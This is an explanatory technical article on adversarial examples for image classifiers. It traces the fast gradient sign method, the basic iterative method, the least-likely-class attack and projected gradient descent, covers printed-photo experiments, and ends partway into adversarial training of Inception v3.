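# From the basic iterative method to projected gradient descent as an adversarial attack

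## The perturbation limit and the fast gradient sign method

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method for making adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets them wrong. The usual target is an image classifier. PGD changes the pixels of a picture in many small steps that raise the classifier's error, and after each step it pulls back any pixel that has moved too far from its original value. Researchers use it to measure how easily they can fool a classifier and to train classifiers that are harder to fool.

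Projected gradient descent (PGD) grew out of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that needs less computation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM, which changes every pixel in a single step, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied the same step repeatedly at a smaller size and named the result the basic iterative method (BIM). The name PGD caught on after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used a multi-step attack with a random starting point in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In the guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), including Kurakin, Goodfellow and Mądry, call BIM and PGD "nearly identical" apart from the random first step.

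### The classifier and its loss

A classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, $x$, and returns a probability for each class. MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, has ten classes and 784 numbers per image. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, also has ten classes and has 3,072 numbers per image, with a red, a green and a blue value for each point. "Pixel" below means one of these numbers.

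Training adjusts the classifier's weights, $\theta$, to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy loss $L(\theta, x, y)$. For a single image $x$ with true class $y$, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $y$. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. To lower the loss, the training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which lists how fast the loss would change with a small change in each weight.

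An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the same algorithm, backpropagation, to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x L$. This gradient has one number per pixel. A positive number means brightening the pixel raises the loss, a negative number means darkening it does, and the size of the number gives the rate.

A higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. With ten classes, the model is certainly wrong once the loss passes about 2.3, because the true class then has a probability below one in ten and some other class must have more. Below about 0.69, the true class has more than half the probability, so the answer is right. In between, the answer depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, accordingly treat raising the loss as a sensible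 approach for an attack that does not guarantee success.

### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

Carlini and colleagues describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker here usually tries to cause any wrong answer, which makes the attack untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong class, and lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the true one.

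The capability is a limit on how far each pixel may move. Call the limit epsilon, $\epsilon$. The set of all images whose every pixel lies within $\epsilon$ of the corresponding pixel of the original is the L-infinity ball around that image, after the L-infinity norm, which measures a change by its largest single entry. The name misleads slightly, because the "ball" is a box with sides of length $2\epsilon$. An altered image must also remain an image, so each pixel has to stay inside the valid range, from 0 for black to 1 for white. On that scale the allowed set is

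$$S = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ 0 \le x'_i \le 1 \ \text{ for every pixel } i\}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a pixel at 0.5 may end anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, but a pixel at 0.98 may only end between 0.88 and 1.

Many papers use the scale on which computers store pixels, from 0 to 255, and write $\epsilon = 8$ for what others, using a scale from 0 to 1, write as 8/255, or about 0.031. A reader who mistakes one scale for the other will be off by a factor of 255. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), 8/255 is the most common setting for CIFAR-10. MNIST experiments allow far more, often 0.25 or 0.3, because MNIST images are nearly black and white and people can still read the digits. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, which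 leaves a classifier no way to tell them apart.

Carlini and colleagues call this kind of constraint "highly limited" as a picture of real threats. They defend it because it is precise enough to support careful work, and because a model that fails within it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too, though a model that passes may still fail against them.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. This is the most common assumption in the field, partly because of Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should not depend on keeping its design secret, and partly because the best-informed attacker gives the hardest test. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but can still mount a transfer attack, computing adversarial examples on one model and using them against another.

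Transfer attacks work because different models share many of their mistakes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, who named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), built them for one small MNIST network and tested them on a second, slightly smaller one. The second network misclassified 20.3% of them. Random noise that was larger on average than the adversarial changes caused no errors in either network.

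Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong class, using a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS. It found an adversarial example for every image they tried, but slowly. With a fixed limit the problem turns round: the size of the change is given, and the attacker looks for the most damaging change of that size. Mądry and colleagues state this as

$$\max_{x' \in S} L(\theta, x', y).$$

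FGSM, BIM and PGD all approximate this maximum. Finding it exactly is infeasible for most networks, because the loss has many local maxima inside the box and a search cannot check every point.

The standard measure of a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit. Ideally it would count only the images for which no successful change exists anywhere in $S$, but an attack can miss one that exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. A stronger attack can later lower the measured value without any change to the model.

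### Deriving the sign step

FGSM replaces the loss near the image with a straight-line approximation. Write $\delta$ for the change to the image and $g$ for the gradient $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$. For a small $\delta$,

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\delta$, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every $\delta_i$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Each pixel contributes its own product $g_i \delta_i$ and no pixel's limit affects another's, so the attacker can solve the problem one pixel at a time. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\delta_i = \epsilon$. If it is negative, the best choice is $-\epsilon$. If it is zero the pixel makes no difference, and the usual convention leaves it alone. Together,

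$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),$$

which is the FGSM formula. The predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. An implementation normally cuts any pixel that leaves the valid range back to 0 or 1 afterwards.

The fast gradient sign method keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. This suits an L-infinity limit, which applies to each pixel separately, so moving the weak pixel less would not let the strong one move further. Under a limit on the total Euclidean length of the change, the best step would follow the gradient itself, with large moves where the gradient is large. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015), which appeared after *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*,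 derives both steps as special cases of one formula.

### A linear example

Goodfellow and colleagues used linear models to explain why such small changes do so much harm. Take a model that multiplies each of 1,000 pixels by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose every weight has magnitude 0.05, some positive and some negative, and let $\epsilon$ be 0.1. The sign step moves each pixel in whichever direction pushes the score the wrong way. Each pixel changes the score by only $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$, but all 1,000 changes have the same sign, so the score moves by 5.

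If each pixel instead changes by the same amount with a random sign, most of the contributions cancel. The typical movement is then $0.005 \times \sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.16, roughly a thirtieth of what the sign step produces.

If the standard logistic function converts the model's score to a probability, the model assigns the correct class a probability of 0.88 for an image with a score of 2. Random changes typically keep this probability between about 0.86 and 0.90. The sign step lowers the score to −3 and the probability to 0.05.

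For $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, Goodfellow and colleagues give the change in the score as $\epsilon m n$. (Their text prints the perturbation as $\operatorname{sign}(w)$, without the factor $\epsilon$ that this result needs.) The change grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the effect of random signs grows only with its square root. With 100,000 weights of the same magnitude, the score would change by 500, compared with typically about 1.6 for random signs. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain how an invisible change could swing a confident prediction. The limit on each pixel stays the same, but the small changes add up to a large change in the score. They attributed the problem to deep networks being too close to linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity.

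### The results of 2014

For logistic regression, a linear model, the sign step gives the exact worst-case perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary images and 99% of the FGSM images at $\epsilon = 0.25$.

Deep networks did little better. At the same limit on MNIST, a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A simple softmax classifier, the many-class version of logistic regression, misclassified 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% at $\epsilon = 0.1$, but that limit applied to images rescaled by preprocessing, so it does not correspond to 0.1 on the ordinary pixel scale.

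All of these figures are dated. They describe networks that nobody had trained to resist attack, under an attack that Carlini and colleagues wrote "was never intended to be a strong attack". *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still evaluates against FGSM alongside PGD, but a good score against FGSM alone is now very weak evidence of robustness.

FGSM was also fast enough for adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Szegedy and colleagues had tried a form of this, but L-BFGS made it too slow to study at length. FGSM needs only one extra gradient per image. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each original image and the loss on its FGSM version, which they recomputed throughout training as the weights changed. The maxout network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.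 Networks trained on random changes of up to the same size still got 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples wrong, depending on the kind of noise.

In these results, the adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of the examples made with its own gradients and 19.6% of those made with the original, undefended network. This is odd because a white-box attacker should do at least as well as one working from a different model. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) later cited the gap as an early hint of gradient masking, where a model's gradient near the image stops being a useful guide for the attacker although damaging changes still exist. Networks trained on FGSM examples can remain highly vulnerable to iterative attacks.

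### One gradient for the whole distance

FGSM exactly maximizes a linear approximation of the loss, so its strength as an attack depends on how accurate that approximation is. It uses the gradient at the original image for the full step of size $\epsilon$, even though the approximation may no longer hold that far away.

FGSM can lower the loss it is meant to raise if the slope changes within the perturbation limit. Suppose an image has one pixel, moving it by $\delta$ changes the loss by $\delta - 20\delta^2$, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The slope at the start is 1, so the predicted gain is 0.1, and FGSM moves the pixel the full distance. But the loss peaks at $\delta = 0.025$ and then falls, and at $\delta = 0.1$ it is 0.1 lower than where it began, so the attack has made the image easier to classify. In a real network thousands of pixels move at once, and moving one can change the slope for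 all the others, so the right sign for a pixel at the start may be wrong partway through the step.

Kurakin and colleagues saw the effect when they ran FGSM against Inception v3, a Google image classifier, on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Even the smallest limit they tried, 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, roughly halved the accuracy. Raising the limit further barely reduced accuracy until about 32. Accuracy fell towards zero only as the limit approached 128, by which point people could not recognise the images either. If the first gradient had stayed reliable, accuracy should have kept falling as the limit rose.

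Tramèr and colleagues measured this shortfall with a one-step attack that works like the fast gradient sign method but targets the class with the lowest predicted probability. On an ordinary Inception v3 and 1,000 test images, it reached on average about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found. The two attacks also perturbed the images in nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

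A weak attack also makes a model look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.7$, a limit at which the attacker could have replaced every image with plain grey. On their own adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with $\epsilon = 8$ on the 0 to 255 scale, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under a 20-step attack with the same limit. They found that at small limits the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM produces examples similar to those an iterative attack would find. At larger limits, an iterative attack is worth the extra computation, which is one pass of backpropagation for every step.

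## The basic iterative method and the least-likely-class attack, 2016

In July 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which applies the FGSM step repeatedly. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* describes the method in only a few lines because the paper is mainly about whether an altered image would still fool a classifier that saw it through a camera, as a robot or a phone would. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker could give the classifier exact pixel values. The researchers compared FGSM with BIM and their variant of it, which targets the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

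### The update rule

BIM starts at the original image and repeats a single update:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, and the step size $\alpha$ is the amount each pixel changes in one step. The expression inside the braces is an FGSM step with $\alpha$ in place of $\epsilon$. The attacker recomputes the gradient at each new image, so a pixel that first gets brighter can later get darker if the sign of its gradient changes.

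The clip then cuts every pixel back into its allowed interval. Kurakin and colleagues defined it as

$$\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'\}_i = \min\{255,\ x_i + \epsilon,\ \max\{0,\ x_i - \epsilon,\ x'_i\}\},$$

which is easiest to read from the inside. The max raises a pixel that has fallen below 0 or below $x_i - \epsilon$, and the min lowers one that has risen above 255 or above $x_i + \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 8$, if a step would take a pixel from its original value of 100 to 109, the clip returns it to 108. The interval always refers to the original image, so the total change cannot build up past $\epsilon$ however long the loop runs. For limits of this per-pixel kind, the clip does the same job as the projection in PGD.

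Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. If the original pixel values are whole numbers, they remain whole numbers at every step, so saving the result requires no rounding.

They ran the loop for $\min(\epsilon + 4,\ 1.25\epsilon)$ steps. For $\epsilon = 4$ the two terms are 8 and 5, so the attack takes 5 steps. For $\epsilon = 8$ they are 12 and 10, which gives 10 steps, and for $\epsilon = 16$ both terms equal 20. Above 16 the first term is the smaller, so a limit of 32 means 36 steps. (At $\epsilon = 2$ the formula gives 2.5, which an implementation has to round.)

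The rule for the number of steps is a heuristic. A pixel that changes by 1 per step needs $\epsilon$ steps to reach its limit, and Kurakin and colleagues wanted enough steps for that without making the experiments too computationally demanding. Attacking 50,000 images at $\epsilon = 16$ takes a million gradient computations with BIM and 50,000 with FGSM.

The steps beyond $\epsilon$ allow for moves in the wrong direction. Each wrong move uses up two steps, because the pixel needs another step to get back. At $\epsilon = 16$ there are four spare steps, so a pixel can go wrong twice and still reach its limit. At $\epsilon = 4$ there is one spare step, and a pixel that goes wrong once ends only 3 away from its original value. The number of spare steps stays at four for every larger $\epsilon$, so at $\epsilon = 128$ it is only 3% of the distance. The number of steps depends only on $\epsilon$,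 so the loss may still be rising when the loop ends.

### Two pixels, worked through

Suppose that only two pixels matter, and write $u$ and $v$ for how far each has moved from its original value. Let $\epsilon$ be 4, let the loss be $u - (v - 1)^2$, and ignore the 0 to 255 range. The loss starts at −1. (A real cross-entropy loss is never negative, but adding a constant would fix that for these two pixels without changing any gradient.)

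The slope in $u$ is 1 everywhere. The slope in $v$ is $-2(v-1)$, which is 2 at the start. Both are positive, so FGSM moves both pixels up by the full 4 and lands on $(4, 4)$, where the loss is $4 - 9 = -5$, lower than the starting loss of $-1$.

BIM with a step of 1 goes as follows.

| Step | Slope in $u$ | Slope in $v$ | Proposed point | After the clip | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | (0, 0) | −1 |
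| 1 | 1 | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | (5, 1) | (4, 1) | 4 |

After the first step the slope in $v$ is zero, so $v$ stays at 1 while $u$ keeps increasing. Clipping has no effect until the fifth step, when it reduces $u$ from 5 to 4. The point $(4, 1)$ is the best in the box, because $u$ cannot exceed 4 and the squared term cannot fall below zero.

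The example suits BIM because the best value of $v$ is exactly one step from the start. If the peak were at 1.5, $v$ would alternate between 1 and 2 for the rest of the run. The example also has only one peak. When the loss has several, BIM climbs the slope at the original image, and its small steps can leave it on a minor peak that a larger step would have passed. Running it again does not help, because it always starts from the original image and follows the same path.

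The step size matters as much as the loop. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), prints the update rule with $\epsilon$ where $\alpha$ should be, which makes the step 4 in the two-pixel example. The first step then goes to $(4, 4)$, as FGSM does. After that, $v$ alternates between 0 and 4, and the attack ends after five steps at $(4, 4)$ with a loss of −5. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which calls BIM the iterative gradient sign method, keeps $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ separate and treats FGSM as the special case with one step and $\alpha = \epsilon$.

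### Aiming at the least likely class

BIM raises the loss for the true class and leaves open which wrong class the model ends up choosing. With the ten digits of MNIST any wrong answer is plainly wrong. Many of ImageNet's thousand classes are near neighbours, and an attack that only pushes away from the true class may turn one breed of sled dog into another. Kurakin and colleagues found such mistakes uninteresting. They wanted errors on the scale of a dog becoming an aeroplane, so they picked the target themselves:

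$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_c\, p(c \mid x).$$

This is the class to which the model gives the lowest probability on the original image. In a well-trained classifier it is usually very unlike the true one. The attacker chooses it once, before the loop starts, and then runs

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t - \alpha \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y_{LL}))\}.$$

The step size, clip and number of steps are the same as in BIM. The plus sign becomes a minus because this attack is targeted, so the attacker has to lower the loss for $y_{LL}$.

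The difference in the kind of mistake shows up in top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model ranks the true class first, and top-5 accuracy, the share for which the true class is among the five most probable. In one sample of 102 images attacked with FGSM at $\epsilon = 16$, Inception v3 had a top-1 accuracy of 36.3% and a top-5 accuracy of 58.8%, so the true class ranked between second and fifth for 22.5% of the images. In a sample attacked with the least-likely-class method at the same limit, both figures were 1.0%.

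### The comparison on 50,000 images

Kurakin and colleagues also ran the two iterative attacks in the Inception v3 test, where FGSM's effect had stayed roughly level up to a limit of about 32. They used the same 50,000 images and limits from 2 to 128. BIM caused more errors than FGSM at limits below about 48 but stopped improving at larger limits. The least-likely-class attack made the classifier mislabel most images even at small limits. They kept their later experiments to $\epsilon \le 16$, where people see the change as slight noise if they notice it at all.

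A few months later, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) gave exact figures for an undefended Inception v3 in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. The model's top-1 accuracy on unaltered images was 78.3%.

| Attack | $\epsilon = 2$ | $\epsilon = 4$ | $\epsilon = 8$ | $\epsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Least-likely-class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

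FGSM left the accuracy between 31% and 37% for perturbation limits from 2 to 32, so twenty steps of BIM gained surprisingly little over a single step. The least-likely-class attack, also with twenty steps, fooled the model on nearly every image. BIM therefore failed to find adversarial examples that existed near most of the images it did not fool.

These figures are dated, and BIM's floor of about a quarter of the images is not typical of iterative attacks today. In a small recent test, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, ran 12 steps of PGD with a step size of 1 against an undefended ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. The model classified five of six images correctly before the attack and none after it at $\epsilon = 2$.

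The top-5 figures may help explain the floor. At $\epsilon = 16$ the model's top-5 accuracy under BIM was 28.8%, only slightly above its top-1 accuracy of 25.9%, so BIM usually either pushed the true class out of the top five or left it in first place. An attack that was generally a bit too weak would have left the true class in second to fifth place more often. BIM seems instead to have made little progress on some of the images.

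BIM can get stuck if the gradient is exactly zero. A classifier computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each score is the probability of that class, with 1 subtracted for the class used as the label. If the label is the true class and the model gives it a probability of exactly 1, all these slopes are zero. Backpropagation then gives a gradient of zero for every pixel, and since the sign of zero is zero, BIM doesn't change the image.

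Mahmood, Manicke and colleagues (*Busting the Paper Ballot*, 2025) found that gradients can be zero even in undefended networks. They trained a small ResNet-20 to tell filled bubbles on a ballot paper from empty ones, then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. The first gradient was exactly zero for all 500 filled and all 500 empty bubbles. For one image of a filled bubble, the network's two scores were 49.2 and −48.6, so far apart that 32-bit arithmetic rounded the probabilities to 1 and 0.

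The least-likely-class attack would not stall in this way. Its loss is computed for a class with a probability near 0, so the slope is about −1 for that class's score and about +1 for the true class's score, even where BIM's gradient is weakest. It is uncertain, though, whether a vanishing gradient held BIM back on Inception v3. Kurakin and colleagues mention that the model's default training includes label smoothing, which trains it to keep its probabilities a little below 1 and so works against such extreme scores.

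### Printing and photographing the images

For the camera experiment, Kurakin and colleagues printed original and altered pictures side by side on a Ricoh MP C5503 office printer at 600 dots per inch. They photographed the sheets with a hand-held Nexus 5X phone, from roughly straight above and in normal indoor light. They did not control the angle, distance or lighting any further, since a real attacker could not control them either. A program then used codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photo and crop out the individual pictures, which Inception v3 classified.

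They tested each attack at $\epsilon = 8$ and $\epsilon = 16$. In the average case, they drew 102 images at random for each setting. In the prefiltered case, they chose 102 images that the model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, assigning the wrong class a probability of at least 0.8. The prefiltered case represents an attacker who tries many pictures on a computer and prints only the most promising.

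To measure what the camera did to the attacks, they introduced the destruction rate:

$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(x^k)\,\bigl(1 - C(x^k_{adv})\bigr)\,C\bigl(T(x^k_{adv})\bigr)}{\sum_k C(x^k)\,\bigl(1 - C(x^k_{adv})\bigr)}.$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the model classifies an image correctly and 0 if not, $x^k_{adv}$ is the altered version of image $k$, and $T$ is the transformation, in this case printing and photographing. The denominator counts the images that the model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The numerator counts how many of those the model classifies correctly again in the photo. Suppose the model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, an attack makes it misclassify 50 of those 80, and it gets 20 of the 50 right again after printing and photographing. The destruction rate is then 20 out of 50, or 40%, and a high rate is bad for the attacker.

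The table gives top-1 figures. The two accuracy columns are for altered images in the average case.

| Attack | $\epsilon$ | Accuracy on files | Accuracy on photos | Destruction rate, average case | Destruction rate, prefiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8 | 30.4% | 49.0% | 33.3% | 14.6% |
| FGSM | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 8 | 26.5% | 51.0% | 52.1% | 64.7% |
| BIM | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
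| Least-likely-class | 8 | 0.0% | 69.6% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| Least-likely-class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Printing and photographing the adversarial images reversed the ranking of the attacks. The least-likely-class attack fooled the model on almost every digital file but was the least effective on paper. At $\epsilon = 8$, the model correctly classified 69.6% of the photos of its images, compared with 76.5% of the photos of the unaltered images in the same batch. FGSM at $\epsilon = 16$, the least effective attack on files, lost almost none of its effect when its images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues estimated that an attacker using it could expect the model to misclassify about two thirds of the photographed images.

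The gap between FGSM and BIM is smaller than the gap between either and the least-likely-class attack. At $\epsilon = 8$ the model classified 49.0% of the FGSM photos and 51.0% of the BIM photos correctly, so an attacker who only counts errors would have had little reason to prefer one to the other. The samples are also small. A percentage measured on about a hundred images can easily be off by ten points, and BIM's average-case destruction rates come from only about fifty images each. But FGSM had a lower destruction rate than BIM at both limits and with both ways of choosing the images, so the order is probably right.

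Prefiltering helped the attacker with FGSM, as intended, but it raised the destruction rate for the iterative attacks, which Kurakin and colleagues had not expected. They suggested that an iterative attack reaches a very confident wrong answer through many pixel changes that depend closely on one another, and that the camera disrupts this dependence.

In the average case at $\epsilon = 16$, about 60% of BIM's successful adversarial images still fooled the classifier after being photographed. The survey *Adversarial Examples* overstates the result when it says that iterative methods "cannot resist" the photo step.

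Kurakin and colleagues also tested simpler disturbances one at a time on 1,000 images, all at $\epsilon = 16$. Changing the brightness or contrast had little effect, with destruction rates below 5% for FGSM and BIM and below 20% for the least-likely-class attack. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression had much more effect, and in the worst cases undid 80 to 90% of the iterative attacks' successes. The three attacks ranked in the same order as they had with printed photographs.

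### Why the one-step changes lasted longer

FGSM moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full $\epsilon$. BIM leaves many pixels somewhere in between, wherever the loss peaked, and its advantage depends on those pixels keeping their values. In the two-pixel example, BIM reached a loss of 4 by stopping $v$ at 1. If the printer makes that pixel three levels brighter, the loss drops to −5. A printer and a phone camera easily shift pixels by that much. Kurakin and colleagues suggested a similar explanation, that iterative methods exploit subtler changes which a photo is more likely to destroy, but they did not test it.

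Part of the effect could come from the choice of images instead. An attack that works on nearly every file also works on the difficult ones, where the model is only just fooled, and those are the most likely to be classified correctly again once photographed. This may well have put the least-likely-class attack at a disadvantage, since at $\epsilon = 16$ it lowered accuracy in its sample from 79.4% to 1.0%. It cannot explain much of the difference between BIM and FGSM, which lowered accuracy by similar amounts at that limit, 53 and 49 points.

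Wu and colleagues provide better evidence that fine detail makes adversarial perturbations fragile. At each step, their attack adds random noise to several copies of the current image, computes the gradient on each copy and uses the average. Averaging mostly cancels small local variations in the loss, so the step follows the broader slope. They computed attacks on one ImageNet network, tested them on another and measured the destruction rate as Kurakin and colleagues had defined it. Adversarial examples made with the averaged gradient survived rotation, blur, noise and JPEG compression much better than ordinary ones, even though the attack had accounted only for noise.

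The pixel limit also favours FGSM, because two attacks with the same $\epsilon$ can change the picture by different amounts, and FGSM uses its whole allowance on nearly every pixel. In the two-pixel example, the FGSM change has a Euclidean length of about 5.7 and the BIM change about 4.1. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) gave each attack the same limit on visible change, as estimated by a model of human perception, and found FGSM the least robust to image transformations. After JPEG compression, 52.3% of FGSM's examples still worked, against 76% for the method the paper proposes. The comparison did not include BIM, so it does not overturn the 2016 ranking, but it suggests that FGSM's robustness comes partly from how researchers measure the size of a change.

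When researchers call BIM stronger than FGSM, they normally mean that it fools the model more often when the model receives the exact image file and both attacks have the same limit per pixel. This is the right meaning for testing a defence, because the tester wants the worst case within that limit. BIM is not necessarily the better choice for someone who has to print the image.

### Attacks that allow for the camera

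BIM is weak on printed images more because of what it optimises than because it iterates. Its update rule uses the loss on the digital file and ignores what happens to the image afterwards. Kurakin and colleagues expected attackers to do better by modelling the physical transformation while constructing the image.

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) use a method they call expectation over transformation. At every step, they apply random changes of scale, angle, brightness, position and noise to the current image and follow the average gradient across the results. They optimise with projected gradient descent, so the attack is iterative, and they target a randomly chosen wrong class.

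Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet images, and an Inception v3 model gave the chosen wrong answer for 96.4% of the randomly transformed versions. They also had a turtle 3D-printed with an altered surface pattern. Of 100 photos taken from many viewpoints, the model classified 82 as a rifle, 16 as something else wrong, and 2 as a turtle. These numbers aren't directly comparable with those of 2016, because Athalye and colleagues penalised overall visible change instead of setting a fixed limit per pixel. They also found that a wider range of transformations generally needs a larger change.

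Xu and colleagues kept the pixel limit and repeated the 2016 experiment more closely, with six ImageNet pictures, a Canon colour laser printer and an iPhone 13 Pro. In some of their attacks, they printed the current image at every step, photographed it and computed the loss on the photo. Backpropagation can't run through a printer, so they computed the gradient as if the printer and camera left the image unchanged. Brightening a pixel in the file normally brightens the same spot in the photo, so the sign of the gradient should usually be right even when its size is wrong, and sign attacks use only the sign. The table shows how many of the six photos the model classified correctly, compared with five without any attack.

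| $\epsilon$ | FGSM on the file | FGSM with the printer in the loop | 12-step PGD on the file | 12-step PGD with the printer in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With the printer in the loop, the iterative attack was clearly better than the single step, fooling the model on all six images at a quarter of the perturbation limit the single step needed. It required a new printout for every step, 113 in total. When the attacks used only the file, the plain PGD images did as well on paper as the FGSM images or slightly better, so FGSM's earlier advantage did not appear. With only six pictures, this is weak evidence against the 2016 ranking. The images made for the printer were also poor attacks as files. At $\epsilon = 4$, the model classified three of the six PGD files correctly but none of the photos.

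Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, printing and scanning 144,000 altered pictures of ballot bubbles to test six attacks on four classifiers. One attack was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the change to each pixel limited to 16/255. On the digital files, APGD reduced the accuracy of two of the networks, a VGG-16 and a ResNet-20, to zero. After printing and scanning, both networks classified all the APGD images correctly.

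A variant of APGD that limits the sum of all the pixel changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels, worked better on printed images. It reduced VGG-16's accuracy to 70.8%, although it had been the weaker of the two attacks against that network on digital images. Kamal and colleagues pass every scan through a neural network that removes printing noise before classification, so the results reflect the whole system, not just the effect of printing.

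They also found that the attacks that worked best when printed were not those whose changes the printer reproduced most faithfully. By two of their three measures, the printer best reproduced the changes from an attack that altered a single pixel, but on paper that attack fooled none of the four classifiers.

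## Training ImageNet models against one-step and iterative attacks

Four months after introducing BIM, Kurakin and colleagues used it to test adversarial training as a defence for Inception v3 on ImageNet. Earlier work had tried defences only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained model resisted one-step attacks almost completely, but it hardly resisted iterative attacks at all.

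### How they trained the model

Kurakin and colleagues trained in batches of 32 images. In each batch they replaced 16 images with adversarial versions, which they made against the network's current weights, and left the other 16 unaltered. The loss for a batch was

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{\text{unaltered}} L(x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{\text{adversarial}} L(x'_i, y_i)\right),$$

with $m = 32$ images in the batch, $k = 16$ adversarial ones and a weight $\lambda$ of 0.3. The denominator comes to $16 + 4.8 = 20.8$, so the adversarial half of the batch carried about 23% of the total weight. Goodfellow and colleagues had weighted the two kinds equally in 2014. Kurakin and colleagues found it important to mix both kinds in one batch, since they used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network by their average and spread across the batch.

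They drew a separate perturbation limit for each adversarial image, at random between 0 and 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, with small limits more likely than large ones. When they kept the limit fixed, the network became robust only at that one value. To make the images they used the one-step version of the least-likely-class attack,

$$x' = x - \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})),$$

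which needs one gradient per image.

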